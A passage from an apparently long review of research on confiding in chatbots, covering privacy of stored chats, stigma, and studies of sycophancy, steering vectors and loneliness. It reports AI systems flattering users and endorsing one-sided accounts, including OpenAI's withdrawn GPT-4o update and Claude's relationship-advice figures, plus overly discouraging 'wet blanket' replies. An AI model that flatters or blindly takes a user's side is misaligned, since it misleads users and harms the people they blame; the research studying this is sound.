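In the study by Volpato and colleagues, one user trusted AI not to "spill information to someone without my permission". That is reasonable as far as gossip goes, since ChatGPT won't tell mutual friends about an affair. But the conversation is also a written record, and a husband who picks up an unlocked phone can read it word for word.

Companies store conversations too. Anthropic and OpenAI could do their log studies only because they had millions of chats to analyse, though software did most of the reading. Some mental health services also have people check messages. Moore and colleagues report that in one trial of the therapy bot Therabot, clinicians reviewed every message the bot sent.

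*Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance* (Schäfer, Krause and Köhler, 2025) surveyed 527 users of Clare, a therapy bot that people talk to by voice or text, and 36% gave avoiding embarrassment as a reason for using it. But Clare's software flags worrying or inappropriate content for human moderators to review. If it detects suicidal thoughts or severe distress, it refers the user to a helpline and blocks further use. Moderators may therefore be most likely to see the messages that users would find hardest to show another person. There are good safety reasons for this, but users may not expect it. General-purpose chatbots have their own rules, and users can't tell what those are from how private a conversation feels.

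Courts can also require companies to keep chats. In May 2025, a US judge in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted. The requirement to keep new conversations ended that September. Under a 1996 Supreme Court decision, US federal courts protect patients from forced disclosure of what they tell a licensed psychotherapist during treatment. ChatGPT users can't count on the same protection because ChatGPT isn't a licensed psychotherapist.

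Shi's participants disagreed about whether an AI or a human would be more confidential. Those who chose AI rated it about a point higher on confidentiality, and those who chose a human rated the human higher by nearly as much. The researchers had described the conversations as anonymous and confidential, so the ratings are evidence of what people believe, not of what companies do with their data.

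Privacy can matter more than judgement. A soldier may hide nightmares on an official form because he is afraid of losing his security clearance, and a kind listener can't prevent that if the record reaches his employer.

### Telling a machine while hiding from people

In *Disclosure is not destigmatization*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue that this openness is not a sign that chatbots reduce the stigma of mental illness, though people sometimes take it as one. A man may tell ChatGPT that he is depressed and still hide it from his wife, his doctor and his boss because he expects them to think less of him. He avoids the stigma by talking to the chatbot, but the stigma is as strong as before. Chen and colleagues call this "stigma buffering", as opposed to stigma reduction.

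Studies usually measure whether people are willing to talk to an AI, rather than whether they have become less ashamed or less afraid of other people's reactions. For example, the soldiers in Lucas's study reported more symptoms to the virtual interviewer, but nobody asked whether their attitudes to mental illness had changed. Many of the other studies are surveys taken at one time, which can't show a change either.

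Some chatbots do seem to reduce stigma, but they are designed for that purpose. Chen and colleagues cite studies of bots that educate users about mental illness or introduce them to a character who has one. After using these bots, people blamed and feared those with mental illness less and kept less distance from them. A private chat with ChatGPT about one's own depression has a different purpose.

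Shi's results give this argument some support, because people learned by talking to a stranger that the stranger was less judgemental than they had feared. Someone who takes every shameful subject to a chatbot never gets the chance to find that out. But they may be right not to confide in the people around them. An employee whose manager mocks people for taking sick leave has good reason to tell ChatGPT about his panic attacks rather than the manager.

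Confiding in a chatbot might also help people tell another person later. Saying "I think I have a drinking problem" for the first time is hard partly because you have to find the words while watching the other person's face. Someone who has already typed the sentence to a chatbot might find it easier to say aloud. Chen and colleagues accept that AI may be an easier first step towards help.

The evidence that people open up to a machine because it doesn't judge them is still thin. Held, Pridgen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Cognitive Reappraisal via Socrates 2.0*, gave 61 adults four weeks' access to a purpose-built tool that questions users about their beliefs. Socrates 2.0 runs on GPT-4o, and a second AI, hidden from users, supervises the conversation. Several participants felt at ease because the tool didn't judge them. One said that such a tool "preps you and warms you" for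 therapy. Another, who described themselves as private, loved "the aspect of it not being a real person".

Participants' social anxiety scores fell slightly, from 8.20 to 7.33 on a scale from 3 to 15. Held and colleagues had no comparison group, so they can't tell whether the tool caused the drop. About three-quarters of the participants had been in therapy before, so most had already told at least one person about a problem.

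To test this directly, researchers could recruit people who are keeping a secret from everyone they know. Some would practise telling it to a chatbot, others would write it in a diary, and a few months later the researchers would ask whether they had told another person. The diary is a useful comparison because it is also private and nonjudgmental. If both groups told people equally often, the benefit would come from putting the secret into words, and the chatbot's sympathetic replies would have added little.

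## GPT-5.6 and agreement that sounds like support

A chatbot that avoids judging its users can still judge the people they complain about. To measure how often this happens, *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 8,930 replies that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote to 2,991 Reddit posts. The study scored how far each reply soothed the poster (Soothe), offered another way of seeing the situation (Reframe), or agreed with the poster about what had happened and who was to blame (Endorse).

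### Nine behaviours and one complaint

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his brother borrowed £600 in the spring and hasn't paid it back. He has just seen photos of the brother on holiday. "He's laughing at me," he writes, "and I'm an idiot for lending it to him."

A clinical psychologist helped Chi and colleagues define nine things a reply can do, any of which could appear in an answer to this man.

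| Group | Behaviour | What a chatbot might write |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | Emotional validation | It makes sense that those photos made you angry. |
| Soothe | Regulatory containment (calming) | You don't have to decide anything tonight. |
| Soothe | Esteem support | Lending him the money was generous. |
| Reframe | Cognitive reappraisal | He may have booked the holiday before he borrowed the money. |
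| Reframe | Psychoeducation | People who feel hurt often read silence as contempt. |
| Reframe | Moral discordance | You weren't an idiot to trust your brother. |
| Endorse | Moral concordance | It's wrong of him to treat you like this. |
| Endorse | Appraisal endorsement | He has no intention of paying you back. |
| Endorse | Emotional amplification | That's outrageous. You should be furious. |

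The researchers grouped the behaviours by factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which scores tend to rise and fall together. Endorse was almost unrelated to Soothe, with a correlation of 0.04, so you can't tell whether a reply takes the writer's side from how comforting it is.

"You weren't an idiot" counts as reframing because it contradicts the man's self-blame, while agreeing that he was an idiot would count as endorsement. The Endorse score therefore measures agreement with the writer's judgements, including harsh ones about themselves, rather than just flattery.

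### Two comforting replies

A reply that soothes and endorses might read: "It makes sense that those photos made you angry. Lending him the money was generous. He has no intention of paying you back, and it's wrong of him to treat you like this. You don't have to decide anything tonight."

A reply that soothes and reframes could keep the same opening and closing sentences but say in between, "He may have booked the holiday before he borrowed the money, or someone else may have paid for it. You could ask him when he can pay you back."

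The first reply states what the brother intends, which the man doesn't know. If he believes it, he may accuse his brother in front of the family and then learn that the brother's girlfriend paid for the trip. The second reply still treats the money as owed and gives him something to ask. It could also be wrong. If the brother has borrowed money three times before and never returned it, the man will rightly feel that the chatbot is making excuses for his brother.

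Neither reply judges the man, so both suit someone ashamed of having lent the money, but the first judges his brother. The difference is easy to miss because hearing someone else blamed is a relief when you have been blaming yourself.

The brother might open the same chatbot and write that his family is hounding him about money on his first holiday in four years. If it agreed with him too, it would have kindly told each brother that the other was wrong.

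### How the researchers scored the replies

The posts came from two Reddit forums for venting and two for advice. Chi and colleagues left out posts with words such as "venting" or "advice", so that the model had to work out from the content what the writer wanted. GPT-5.6 answered every post three times: once with no added instruction, once as the writer's close friend and once as the writer's licensed therapist. Because the posts were the same for all three prompts, they can't explain differences in the replies between prompts.

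Two other models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, scored the replies. They gave each behaviour a 0 if it was absent and rated its severity from 1 to 4 if it was present. For appraisal endorsement, a hedged guess such as "It really does look like they weren't prioritizing your needs there" scores 2, and stating another person's hidden motives with complete certainty scores 4. The Endorse score is the average of its three behaviours. A reply with a 3 for blaming the brother, a 2 for guessing at his motives and a 0 for amplification would score about 1.7.

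The yes-or-no step gives a figure that is easy to interpret, the share of replies in which a behaviour appears. It also separates noticing a behaviour from grading it. However, the line between 0 and 1 is unclear, because the example of level 1 amplification, "That sounds frustrating", doesn't amplify anything. A judge could reasonably give it either score.

Chi and colleagues told the judges to describe what a reply did and ignore whether it was the right thing to say. Their percentages therefore measure how often replies expressed endorsement, without showing how often that was a mistake.

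### What GPT-5.6 did

Each soothing behaviour appeared in 80% to 93% of GPT-5.6's replies, each reframing behaviour in 68% to 85%, and each endorsing behaviour in 19% to 40%. At least two replies in five therefore contained some endorsement, and the share is higher if the three endorsing behaviours often appeared in different replies. Amplification, such as "That's outrageous", was the rarest of the three at 18.6%, and GPT-5.6 more often agreed calmly.

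Both added prompts made replies more soothing, but they had opposite effects on the other measures. The table shows the change from the default, in standard deviations.

| Prompt | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Licensed therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

GPT-5.6 agreed with the writer more often as a friend than as a therapist. The share of replies in which it treated the writer's guesses about motives or outcomes as fact was 13 percentage points higher, and the share in which it agreed about blame was 7 points higher. Length doesn't explain this, because the gap in Endorse grew from 0.31 to 0.43 when the researchers adjusted for it. Still, the therapist prompt lowered endorsement by only a tenth of a standard deviation, so someone who tells ChatGPT to act as a therapist can expect only a little less agreement.

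Venting drew more endorsement than advice-seeking, by 0.31 standard deviations, or 0.23 after adjusting for things like topic, post length and how negative the post was. These were different posts, mostly by different people, so unmeasured differences could account for part of the gap. Venting may also give a model more to agree with. In a larger collection of posts, 14,040 people who had used both kinds of forum used much more all-or-nothing language when they vented than when they sought advice.

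The gap between the friend and therapist prompts was also wider for venting. Someone who vents to a chatbot playing a friend is therefore especially likely to have their version of events confirmed, and may not have asked for an opinion on it. Venting was the most common use among the people Ajmani and colleagues surveyed about a crisis.

The study covers only first replies, so it can't show how agreement builds up or fades over a conversation. If the man wrote back that his brother had done the same thing before, GPT-5.6 might well reframe less.

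### What trained and untrained readers noticed

To check the AI judges, two annotators from a university counselling programme scored 60 of the replies without knowing which prompt had produced them. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.80 for Soothe and 0.69 for Reframe. For Endorse it was only 0.40, with an uncertainty range from 0.04 to 0.64, so even people with clinical training often disagree about whether a reply endorses.

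The AI judges matched the average of the two annotators' scores fairly well on Endorse, at 0.63 and 0.65. This doesn't show that they are better than the annotators, because averaging two people's scores reduces the effect of each person's quirks.

Chi and colleagues then asked 94 US adults without such training to look for the same behaviours. Each read one post and its three replies, and about three people rated each reply. A majority of raters spotted only 18 of the 30 endorsements that both annotators had found (60%), though with so few cases the real figure could be between 42% and 75%. They caught 86% of the soothing and 67% of the reframing, so endorsement wasn't clearly harder to spot than reframing. But the raters agreed with each other much less about endorsement, scoring 0.08 on a scale where 1 is full agreement, compared with nearly 0.3 for the other two behaviours, which is a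 stronger sign that endorsement is difficult to spot.

The readers also found the replies about equally helpful. On a scale from 0 to 4, the friend version averaged 2.87, the therapist version 2.78 and the default 2.73. But they were judging replies to strangers. The man with the brother might have a much stronger preference, probably for a reply that doesn't defend him.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

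A developer who relies on users' ratings can overlook endorsement in the same way. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began reverting to an earlier version three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

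The company had started using the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT as an extra training signal. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The man might well give a thumbs-up to the reply that condemned his brother, who would have no chance to rate it.

Before the release, the standard tests looked good and a small group of users liked the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. The company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*) and put the number of weekly users at 500 million. In its later explanation, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT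 for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier.

### What agreeable advice does to an apology

The GPT-5.6 study didn't follow anyone after they read a reply. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used three experiments with 2,405 participants to test how agreement affects people.

The researchers first gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post. On average, the models approved of what the writer had done in 51% of cases. Because the sample included only such posts, the figure measures how often the models contradicted a clear verdict, not how often they are too lenient in general.

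In the most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version endorsed what they had done and the other disapproved. People who talked to the agreeable version felt more in the right, by 1.04 points out of 7. They were also less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour, by 0.49 points. In the two experiments with imagined conflicts, this willingness was lower by 1.45 and 1.03 points. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after disapproving replies, compared with 50% after agreeable ones.

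People trusted the reply less when told that an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested stronger warnings in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people talk to an agreeable chatbot about a conflict. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. These people trusted the chatbot slightly less but felt just as understood by it, and the warning had no reliable effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

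A weakness of Cheng's experiments is that the other chatbot actively disapproved, which may have pushed people towards apologising as much as agreement held them back. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a neutral chatbot instead, which required a second step to remove the affirming language from GPT-4o's replies. In one of its studies, with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the agreeable version didn't make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's point of view less, than a conversation with the neutral one. Both results may be right, since someone can feel less inclined to apologise without blaming the other person more. But the harm from agreement alone is probably smaller than Cheng's figures suggest.

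Agreement may also affect conversations with people outside the conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues had 592 people discuss a personal problem with either the agreeable or the neutral chatbot, then imagine discussing it with someone close to them. Those who had used the agreeable version expected that making that person understand would take more effort (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26). In a separate study with four conversations a week for three weeks, users of the agreeable version ended up slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they saw other people just as much.

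When 500 people tried unlabeled agreeable, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% wanted to continue with the agreeable one, often because they felt it understood them best. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, however, users ranked honesty above warmth. People can want honesty from a chatbot and still not notice when a warm reply lacks it.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) report more reassuring results in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 participants AI advice on 30 kinds of decision from economics and the social sciences. On average, the advice moved people away from their initial leanings, though more sycophantic advice did so less. Participants didn't prefer more sycophancy. The contrast may come from the kind of question, since an AI can give someone choosing an investment a lot of new information, but in a family quarrel it has only one relative's account.

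### How newer models score

Anthropic's 2026 study of personal guidance found that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations overall but in 25% of those about relationships. In a typical case, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. Users disputed Claude's answers in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with 15% on average in other areas. Across all kinds of guidance, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back and 9% where they didn't.

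The company then trained its next models on invented relationship conversations with the same kinds of pressure. To test them, it had them continue real conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often on relationships as Opus 4.6. The test may favour newer models because Anthropic chose conversations where older ones had failed, and the models also differ in other ways, so the new training data may not explain the whole improvement.

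Anthropic reports that the later Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 and gives slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

Evidence conflicts on whether sycophancy is getting worse across the industry. Conlon and Schwardmann found that leading models are not becoming more sycophantic. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news article by Губайловский, describes a Stanford study of known weaknesses in language models. Almost half of the weaknesses disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but sycophancy was one of three that got worse. Researchers also test for different kinds of sycophancy. A model may learn to stop agreeing with factual errors, such as that Nice is the capital of France, and still agree when a user says their brother is a thief.

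### When someone needs to be believed

Developers who train a chatbot to agree less could remove something people need. *I Understand How You Feel* (Pang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that validating statements lowered pain in people with chronic pain. The paper also tested whether Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now old model, could tell when a validating reply was called for. The model identified 94% of the cases that called for one, but only 38% of its yes answers were right, barely better than the 36% it would have scored by answering yes every time. A model like that could improve its timing without becoming less warm.

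Validation may not be enough for someone who is being mistreated. Suppose a woman writes that her boyfriend reads her messages, keeps her bank card and tells her she is too sensitive. She may already have told a friend who didn't believe her. A chatbot that suggests the boyfriend may be anxious about losing her is offering reappraisal, but it may also be repeating his excuse. Recommending that she talk to him calmly about her feelings could put her in danger.

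Chi and colleagues accept that moral agreement can be right for someone who has been treated unfairly. But their scoring counts "He shouldn't be controlling your money" as endorsement, just as it counts "It's wrong of him to treat you like this" for the man with the £600 loan. A chatbot that scored zero on Endorse would therefore fail a woman whose money is being controlled, because it could not tell her that this is wrong.

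The experiments on apologies don't cover the case of a woman who says sorry every time her boyfriend shouts. Cheng's imagined conflicts came from people the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the warning-label study recruited people who had been in disputes over things like excluding someone or making someone uncomfortable. Being less willing to apologise is a loss when you owe an apology, but it might be a gain for her.

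The chatbot can't solve this by believing every user, because the boyfriend can write to it too. He might say that his girlfriend is secretive and hopeless with money, and ask whether he is right to look after her card.

A better approach is to separate what someone did from why they did it. The chatbot can take the woman's report seriously and tell her that keeping a partner's bank card and reading her messages is controlling, whatever he feels. It doesn't need to claim that he never loved her. It should also ask whether she is afraid of him and whether she has any money he can't reach. If her account is exaggerated, those questions do little harm, whereas doubting a true account could leave her without help. But chatbots may not keep asking questions. *When Chatbots Accommodate* found that over four weeks of use, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions.

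By the same standard, the boyfriend would get an answer he doesn't want. A chatbot could acknowledge that he is worried about money and still tell him to give the card back.

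## What a month of daily conversation changes

Most of the experiments on comfort, judgement and agreement last for a single conversation, but someone who talks to a chatbot every evening has about thirty in a month. Alongside their analysis of ChatGPT logs, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a 28-day trial in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial's main results.

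### Nine ways of using ChatGPT

The researchers randomly assigned each participant a topic and a way of talking to ChatGPT. Some people received a personal prompt every day, some received a non-personal one, and the rest could talk about anything. Within each topic, some typed, some spoke to a version with a neutral, professional voice, and some spoke to one with a more expressive voice. All nine groups used GPT-4o.

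Fang and colleagues measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, which resembles addiction. In the revised version of their paper, they report no significant effect of the assigned topic or mode on these outcomes. In the first version, from March 2025, they suggested that voice might protect people from loneliness and dependence as long as they didn't use it too much, so early news stories about the trial can sound more definite than the later analysis.

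Participants had to talk to the chatbot for five minutes a day but could continue for as long as they liked. Those who talked longer tended to have worse outcomes: they were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, saw less of other people, and showed more signs of problematic use.

This link doesn't show that longer use harmed participants, because the researchers didn't assign how long each person used the chatbot. Suppose a man's girlfriend moves out in the second week. He is lonelier, stops going out and talks to ChatGPT for an hour a night. His data would strengthen the link between heavy use and loneliness even if those conversations made his month a little easier. Adjusting for how lonely he was on the first day wouldn't solve the problem, because she hadn't left yet. But the conversations could also have made him lonelier, if they replaced calls to a friend who would have cheered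 him up.

Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can compare ways of using a chatbot but not use with non-use. If a month with ChatGPT made people in all nine groups slightly lonelier, or slightly less lonely, comparing the groups would not show it.

### Whom people said they would rather talk to

Shi and colleagues later analysed a different question from the same trial. Before and after the month, participants said whom they would choose to vent to or talk to about personal issues. The options were a chatbot, a human online, a human in person and no preference, and participants could tick more than one.

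| Assigned topic | Chose AI, before and after | Change (points) | Chose a human, before and after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% to 43.2% | +11.6 | 82.6% to 72.3% | −10.3 |
| Open-ended | 24.9% to 34.4% | +9.5 | 80.5% to 75.1% | −5.4 |
| Non-personal | 20.2% to 19.0% | −1.2 | 83.1% to 81.6% | −1.5 |

In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi and colleagues report that in the personal group, the share of people choosing a human fell by 10.3% and the share choosing AI rose by 11.6%. The table shows that these are percentage points. In relative terms, about 12% fewer people chose a human and 37% more chose AI.

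The two changes don't mean that a tenth of the group switched from people to ChatGPT. The final shares add up to 115.5%, so at least 15.5% of the group ticked both. Someone who moved from "human" to "no preference" would also lower the human share without raising the AI share. After a month of personal conversations with ChatGPT, far more people still chose a human than chose AI.

Getting used to ChatGPT can't explain the shift, because the people with non-personal prompts used it every day too and hardly changed. The open-ended group's preference for AI rose almost as much as the personal group's, even though emotional support made up only 9.6% of its conversations, compared with 43.1% in the personal group. A few emotional conversations may be enough to change people's minds, or people may like a chatbot more when they can choose what to talk about. The fall in the open-ended group's preference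 for humans was not significantly different from the fall in the non-personal group.

The groups also differed before the trial began. In the personal group, 31.6% already chose AI, compared with 20.2% in the non-personal group. If the groups were of similar size, a gap this wide would occur by chance well under 1% of the time. Dropouts could explain it, because people who disliked discussing their troubles with a machine had more reason to quit if their prompts were personal. The trial enrolled 2,539 people, but the analysis covers 981 because many left, missed too many daily tasks or skipped a survey.

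After Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial preferences, the personal group's odds of choosing AI at the end were still about three times those of the non-personal group. The adjustment doesn't account for people who left the study, so the result probably applies best to people willing to talk to a chatbot about themselves for a month.

It also concerns what people said they would do, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't track whom participants actually turned to. Fang and colleagues found that the assigned topic had no significant effect on how much the same people socialised. That is somewhat reassuring, although people could see their friends as often as before and stop telling them what was wrong.

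### How one choice can lead to the next

Shi and colleagues explain the shift as path dependence, the same pattern they saw after five-minute chats with an AI or a stranger. They compare it to going back to a colleague who once responded warmly to a personal problem.

They argue that the pull is stronger with a chatbot because it gives its users fewer reasons to talk to someone else. A colleague is sometimes busy, distracted or in a bad mood, and each disappointing conversation is a reason to try another person.

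The details of the conversations fit this account. Shi and colleagues used automated classifiers to measure 13 behaviours, such as sharing a problem or expressing empathy, and 12 of them predicted people's final preferences. The exception was how often ChatGPT asked for personal information, which predicted neither preference. Each standard-deviation increase in how much ChatGPT validated a person's feelings was associated with about twice the odds of that person choosing AI at the end. But the researchers did not assign these behaviours at random, and someone who is warming to ChatGPT may tell it more about their feelings, which gives it more to validate.

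Path dependence can also shift preferences back towards people. In the shorter experiments, talking to a kind stranger made participants more willing to choose a human. Shi and colleagues say it is hard to tell how far the shift towards AI would go. It might level off, or some people might eventually stop wanting human support.

### Turning friendliness up and down

Chatbots differ in how strongly they encourage friendship with their users. Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, varied this directly for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025).

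A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers of calculation before it picks the next word. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the model's replies in some direction:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the original activations, v is the steering vector and λ sets the vector's strength. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. In this study, a positive λ made the model warmer, funnier and more likely to claim to have feelings or experiences, and a negative λ made it formal and distant.

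To find v, Kirk and colleagues collected thousands of pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same message, but one tried to build a relationship and the other avoided it. A training program adjusted v until adding it made the friendly replies more likely and subtracting it made the distant ones more likely.

The researchers steered the model instead of telling it to be friendly, because a user can undo such an instruction by asking the chatbot to behave more like a tool. In simulated tests of such requests, the behaviour of models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while that of the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

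The vector used to adjust the model's friendliness also changed its sycophancy. Its average score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = +1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used. Participants with a friendlier chatbot therefore probably had a more agreeable one too.

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to a steered version of Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five steering settings, from −1 to +1, to either emotional topics or UK politics, and to a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had only one session and answered more questions roughly a month later.

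### Liking the chatbot less and missing it more

Kirk and colleagues distinguish liking something from wanting it. The two usually go together, but a person can keep reaching for their phone long after they have stopped enjoying it.

In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the distant ones by 11 points out of 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people tired of the relationship-seeking versions and warmed to the distant ones. At no point did people find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful than the distant ones.

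People liked the model best when its friendliness was set to about λ = 0.5, and liked it less at full strength. The researchers scored 100 other models on the same scale and put the typical 2025 model at 0.28, already fairly close to the level people liked best.

As a measure of attachment, participants rated each week how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended. These ratings were 6 points higher for the relationship-seeking versions, and they rose over the month while people's sense of being understood fell. At the end, 44% chose to say goodbye to the chatbot, although this took extra time. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session.

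Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. Some of it may be the mild regret people feel at the end of anything they have done every day for a month.

For 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a sign that dependency may be forming. They express the added risk as a "number needed to harm", the number of people who must use one version instead of another for one extra person to show the pattern:

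number needed to harm = 1 / (p₁ − p₀)

where p₁ and p₀ are the shares of people who show it with each version. For a relationship-seeking chatbot and emotional topics together, the number was 11, a difference of about nine percentage points. The pattern is a long way from a diagnosis of addiction, however, because it reflects only the direction in which people's ratings moved over four weeks.

### A better mood but no better health

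In the emotional conversations, participants also rated their mood just before and after talking. The relationship-seeking versions improved mood about 2.5 points more than the distant ones did, but this benefit shrank as the sessions went on.

After a month, the friendly version had no clear benefit over the distant one for emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact into one score for emotional health and one for social health. Users of the two versions differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health, with an uncertainty range of −0.05 to 0.05, which is narrow enough to rule out all but a very small average effect. They differed by 0.04 standard deviations in social health, which could easily be chance.

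People who spent the month discussing their emotions ended up with slightly lower emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who spent it discussing politics. To see whether the emotional conversations had done harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had only one session. Emotional health was 0.09 standard deviations higher in the politics group than in the one-session group, and about the same in the emotions group as in the one-session group.

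Kirk and colleagues conclude that the emotional conversations may have kept people from doing something else that could have benefited them. This part of the evidence is weak, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one session or a month of them. The paper also gives the figure of 0.09 an uncertainty range of 0.08 to 0.25, which is so lopsided that it may be a misprint.

Giving the chatbot memory made no difference to users' health in this trial, though people whose chatbot had memory saw it as slightly more of a friend. In *Tailored to you*, 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. How close they felt to it also depended more on repeated use than on whether it had any information about them.

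### Advice that people followed

People may still benefit from a chatbot if it helps them solve a problem. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,302 UK residents. The study is not fully independent of Kirk's, since both come from the UK AI Security Institute and share several researchers.

Most participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked to it about hobbies. About 95% of participants answered further questions two to three weeks later.

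By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had discussed hobbies. Even among people who called their problem very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice. These figures are self-reported, so someone who went to bed early once might count that as following advice about sleep.

Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower on wellbeing than people who had discussed hobbies, perhaps because 20 minutes of thinking about debt or a failing marriage is unpleasant. The difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice they got reported feeling better than people who didn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies.

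People followed the chatbot's advice slightly more often when it had background information about them (77.7% compared with 73.6%). Their wellbeing at the follow-up was also slightly higher than that of people whose chatbot lacked this information, but no higher than the hobby group's.

Averages can hide harm to a minority, so Luettgau and colleagues counted the people whose depression or anxiety noticeably worsened. They made up about 6% to 8% of every group, including the hobby group. This is reassuring about a single conversation in the general population, but less so about ordinary use by vulnerable people, because the researchers' software also screened every reply for harmful advice before participants saw it.

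Every group in the study used a chatbot, and chatting with a friendly chatbot about a hobby such as gardening may itself cheer people up. The study therefore shows that discussing a personal problem was no better than discussing a hobby, but not whether both helped a little or neither did.

### Five weeks of emotional conversations with four assistants

In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft researchers and their colleagues compared two groups over five weeks in the summer of 2024. One group of 89 people used ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for social and emotional conversations for at least ten minutes a day. The other 60 people used the internet and AI as they normally would.

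The researchers estimated the effect by difference-in-differences:

effect = (A_end − A_start) − (B_end − B_start)

A is the average for the people who had emotional conversations, and B is the average for the others. Subtracting B's change from A's removes the effect of anything that influenced everyone, such as a news story that made people warier of AI.

Chandra and colleagues report that people's attachment to the AI rose by 33 percentage points and their perception of it as empathic rose by 26 points. By the end of the study, those who had emotional conversations were also more comfortable asking AI for personal help.

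These are large changes, but the design probably made them larger. People in the active group rated the chatbot they had just been given, which they could hardly have been attached to on the first day, while the others rated AI in general. The researchers' suggested activities included trying to build a friendship or a deep emotional relationship with the chatbot, so some of the participants who became attached were following a suggestion. The researchers had also recruited lonely people in the hope of seeing a larger effect.

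The results show that people can grow fond of an ordinary assistant within weeks, but not whether this is good for them, because the weekly surveys didn't track loneliness or general wellbeing.

### A fellow student, a chatbot or a diary

None of these studies included a human partner, but *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) did. The trial recruited 296 students in their first semester at university. For two weeks, each student texted every day with a randomly chosen fellow student, texted with a chatbot called Sam, or wrote a journal entry. The entry was one sentence long, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026).

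Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam, which the researchers designed as a supportive friend, reduced loneliness no more than the journal did. Yet Freeland Fisher points out in *The human advantage we're not leveraging* that students generally felt good while chatting with either partner. Like Kirk's mood ratings, this shows that people can enjoy a conversation and be no less lonely two weeks later.

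Psychologist Nicholas Epley told Fortune (2026) that a conversation with a chatbot doesn't give people the "sense of being known by another person". That may be the reason, but the human partners were also new to the same university, so they could recommend a cheap place to eat, complain about the same lectures or suggest meeting for coffee. A middle-aged stranger in another country could get to know someone just as well but might have helped less.

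Sam was closer to a companion app than to ChatGPT, and students who text a chatbot every day because a researcher asked them to differ from people who open ChatGPT after an argument. The trial is still the best evidence here on whether a friendly chatbot can replace a person, because it measured what people would have gained from a person instead.

### Weaker ties or missed chances

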